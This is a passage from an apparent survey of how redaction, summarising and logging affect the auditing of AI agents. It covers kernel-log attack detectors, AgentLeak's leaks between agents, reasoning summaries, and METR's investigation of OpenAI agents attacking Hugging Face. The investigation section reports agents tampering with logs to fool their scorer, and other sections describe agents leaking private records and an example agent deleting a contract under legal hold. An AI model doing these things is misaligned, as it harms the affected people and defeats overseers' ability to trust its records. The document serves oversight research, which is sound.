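A fuller record contains more private information, so a developer will probably redact more before sharing it. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how redaction affects a detector. They collected 4,047 sessions of an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 working in a container, some with planted attacks. Besides the transcript, they logged the tools' requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer.

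Their detector was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it to recognise attacks from a short summary of this log, then tested it on families of attack that were not in the training data. The summary gives the number of operations of each kind, the number of different files touched, the network addresses contacted, and the names of temporary files. For the redacted version, they replaced every outside address with the same general label and hid the names of most temporary files, but left all the counts unchanged.

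They measured the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{harmful}} > S_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{harmful}} = S_{\text{safe}})$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If every run, safe or harmful, had the same transcript, any detector would score 0.5.

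| Training summaries | Test summaries | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.922 | 0.887–0.958 |
| Original | Redacted | 0.620 | 0.551–0.690 |
| Redacted | Redacted | 0.759 | 0.686–0.836 |

The detector did only a little better than guessing on redacted summaries when it had not been trained on them. Training on them recovered almost half of the loss, which suggests that much of the problem was the unfamiliar format. The remaining gap, from 0.759 to 0.922, is a better measure of how much the hidden names contributed to detection.

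Even that gap may be larger than it would be with real attacks. For safety, King and colleagues directed the planted attacks to network addresses reserved for documentation, which ordinary work has little reason to contact. A detector that sees the addresses could learn to recognise those ranges. Hiding the addresses would then remove a clue that exists only in this test, along with any real evidence. Repeating the experiment with ordinary-looking addresses would show how much of the gap remains.

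Even without redactions, the summary would be little help with the legal hold, because summarising removed the decisive fact that the agent touched the contract. The summary gives the number of files the agent touched but names only the temporary ones.

System logs can also contain evidence that a complete transcript lacks. In one type of attack, a tool secretly reads a password and copies it to a log, and neither step appears in the transcript. Ten detectors had an average AUROC of 0.586 on this attack when they used the transcript and the tools' descriptions, and 0.976 when they used the system log. On an attack that manipulates the text an agent retrieves, they did better with the transcript (0.906) than with the system log (0.703). King and colleagues used these same records to decide whether an attack had taken effect, which may favour whichever record contains the sign they looked for.

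### Leaks outside the final answer

A transcript that contains only the agent's final answer leaves out even more, especially when agents work in teams. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tests pairs of agents in which a coordinator hands work to a second agent. Its 1,000 scenarios come from healthcare, finance, law and business, and each contains private details that the agents don't need for the task. In one workflow it describes, an agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but passed the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

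They ran the scenarios with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept 4,979 runs. Unneeded details appeared in the final answer in 27.2 percent of the runs, in the messages between agents in 68.8 percent, and in at least one of the answer, the messages or the shared memory in 68.9 percent. In 2,076 runs, or 41.7 percent, the messages or shared memory contained unneeded details but the final answer did not.

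An audit of the final answers misses about 60 percent of the runs with a leak. An audit of the messages between agents would find nearly all of these runs, since checking the other two places adds only 0.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the figure for output-only audits as 41.7 percent of violations missed, but that is a share of all runs, including those without a leak.

Reading only the final answer can also make a safeguard look much better than it is. On a smaller set of difficult scenarios, a filter on the agents' output reduced leaks in the final answer from 48 percent to 1 percent. Leaks in the messages and memory stayed at 31 percent because the filter did not apply to those channels.

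El Yagoubi and colleagues count as a leak any unneeded detail that one agent passes to another, even if both belong to the same hospital and no outsider reads it. The 41.7 percent therefore measures unnecessary sharing, not how often patients' records reach outsiders. A language model made most of the detections, although an expert who reviewed 100 of them agreed with 94.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a smaller test of four common programs for building agents, only 28 to 35 percent of runs had leaks in the messages. The paper attributes the lower rate to the absence of attackers, but the rate in the main experiment's scenarios without attackers was 69.3 percent, so something else must explain the difference. Missing runs add much less uncertainty. The researchers excluded 21 of 5,000 runs for timeouts or incomplete records, which could move the 41.7 percent figure by about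 0.2 points either way.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many outsiders also don't get the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, lists what customers could get in May 2026. OpenAI returned a summary of the reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic offered the reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all, and some of its models left it out by default. Google displayed the reasoning in its web console but was less explicit about whether customers' programs could get the raw text.

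A summary can soften what the model wrote. Suppose the agent reasons that the contract is on hold but nobody is likely to check, and then deletes it. A summary might read "The assistant considered the file's status and completed the clean-up". The tool calls still show the deletion, but the reader can't tell that the agent knew about the hold and chose to ignore it.

Showing reasoning in full for some models but only in summary for others also makes comparisons unfair. A tester who counts how often agents mention being in a test will probably count fewer mentions for a model that returns only summaries, even if its full reasoning contains as many as that of a model whose reasoning is open.

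*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured a related loss in open models, which show all their reasoning. The models answered questions that came with a misleading hint. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a judge who read only the answers would have missed that influence in 55.4 percent of cases, and in more than 90 percent for two of the models. In 11.8 percent of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it, so even the raw text can leave out what influenced an answer.

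That experiment compares reasoning with answers, not with summaries. Williams and colleagues likewise withheld all of the reasoning from their labelling model, and the rise in error could have been due to chance. To measure what a summary loses, a researcher would have the same judge label the same runs twice, once with the raw reasoning and once with the summary.

When a long run fills the model's memory, the harness may also replace the agent's earlier messages with a summary. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that this can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A judge who reads the employee's original request would then think the agent had ignored an instruction it no longer had. The transcript therefore needs to show when the harness shortened the agent's memory and what was left.

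### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

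The investigators had access to much more than a published transcript, including the agents' reasoning. One of them writes, in a thread that The Code reposted, that they used AI models to help with the work. They gained "some understanding" of the events and a good overall picture of how the agents reasoned about certain topics, such as whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted.

The investigators needed help because there was so much material. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages on the agents' shared board at more than 70,000. If the three investigators had split the messages and done nothing but read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message. Their conclusions must therefore rest partly on summaries and searches.

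OpenAI also defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to 13, as Greenblatt notes in a post with the same title as the report (2026). Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) gives a longer scope, June 26 to July 13. The count of about 1,200 agents applies to the shorter period.

The report begins by stating that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. The statement is useful because it tells readers that three outsiders considered the unmarked cuts unimportant, but it can't cover records that the investigators never saw.

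Even an unredacted record can be false if the agents can write to it. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program that scored them. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A tester can guard against this by having a separate program record the tool calls where the agents can't reach them.

### Why developers redact and summarise

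Developers often have good reasons to remove material. A trace from a real office contains employees' messages and customers' details, and those people never agreed to publication. A trace of a successful attack can teach others to repeat it. King and colleagues could plan to release their collection partly because they used fake passwords and harmless addresses from the start. A benchmark's hidden scenarios and answers also lose their value if they appear online, because developers may train new models on them, even by accident.

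People summarise traces because they are too long to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one test of AI research in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 assistants, which produced 89 percent of the text.

### Limiting the loss

The simplest safeguard is to run the oracle on the full trace before redacting it and publish the verdict with the redacted text. Readers then have to trust the developer's oracle, but the redaction can't change the verdict.

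Controlled access reduces the need for trust. In the earlier example, with 100 of 1,000 runs withheld, the developer could let an independent reviewer read 30 of the 100, chosen at random. If the reviewer found no violations in those 30, then with 95 percent confidence the withheld runs would contain at most 8. The possible range for the violation rate across all 1,000 runs would narrow from 4.5–14.5 percent to 4.5–5.3 percent, and the developer would not have to publish any of the withheld text.

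A redaction can hide a file's name but keep the property that the policy depends on. If the developer replaces a contract's name with "file 3, contract, on hold" instead of a black bar, a reader can still tell that the agent broke the policy. If each file keeps the same label throughout, the reader can also check that the agent deleted the same file whose details it read. The labels must be accurate, and very detailed ones may reveal what the developer meant to hide.

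The developer should mark every cut, because a reader who sees no approval in the transcript may otherwise conclude that nobody gave one. The developer should also state how many runs are missing and why, because readers need the number to calculate the range of possible rates.

When the run recorder described in *NovaFabric* removes a secret, it adds a signed statement saying so. It also seals the record so that later changes can be detected. In tests, it removed all 14 types of planted password and key, left all nine harmless lookalikes alone, and detected the three kinds of tampering that the researcher tried. But whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record. The recorder also captured only about 65 percent of the types of evidence that the test scenarios called for, so a sealed record can still be incomplete.

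Pilditch and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built a program that links each statement in a summary to its source. It divides a run into phases, uses language models to label them, and lets a reader click from a label to the part of the transcript it describes. It also marks where the harness shortened the agent's memory. In the shared-folder example, a reader who saw the label "checked files before deleting" could confirm that the agent had read the contract's details.

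The links make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. Readers can click a label to catch a false statement in the summary, but a check that the summary leaves out has no label. Pilditch and colleagues also warn that several models can agree on a wrong label. The program classifies the assistants by their instructions, which may differ from what they did.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for how well a record lets someone reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. The full proposal covers eight properties, including whether the record shows the agent's permissions and what the monitor could see. The version Solozobov tested checks twelve fields, which are separate from the twelve that Kekatos and colleagues propose. Four sets of existing traces scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none contained enough information to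 replay a decision under changed conditions.

This single-author preprint involved no new runs and hasn't shown that judges make fewer mistakes on records with higher scores. A record can also score high while lacking information a judge needs. If the twelve fields count equally, as the published values suggest, a log missing only the approval field would score 0.917, but a judge still couldn't tell whether the lawyers had released the contract.
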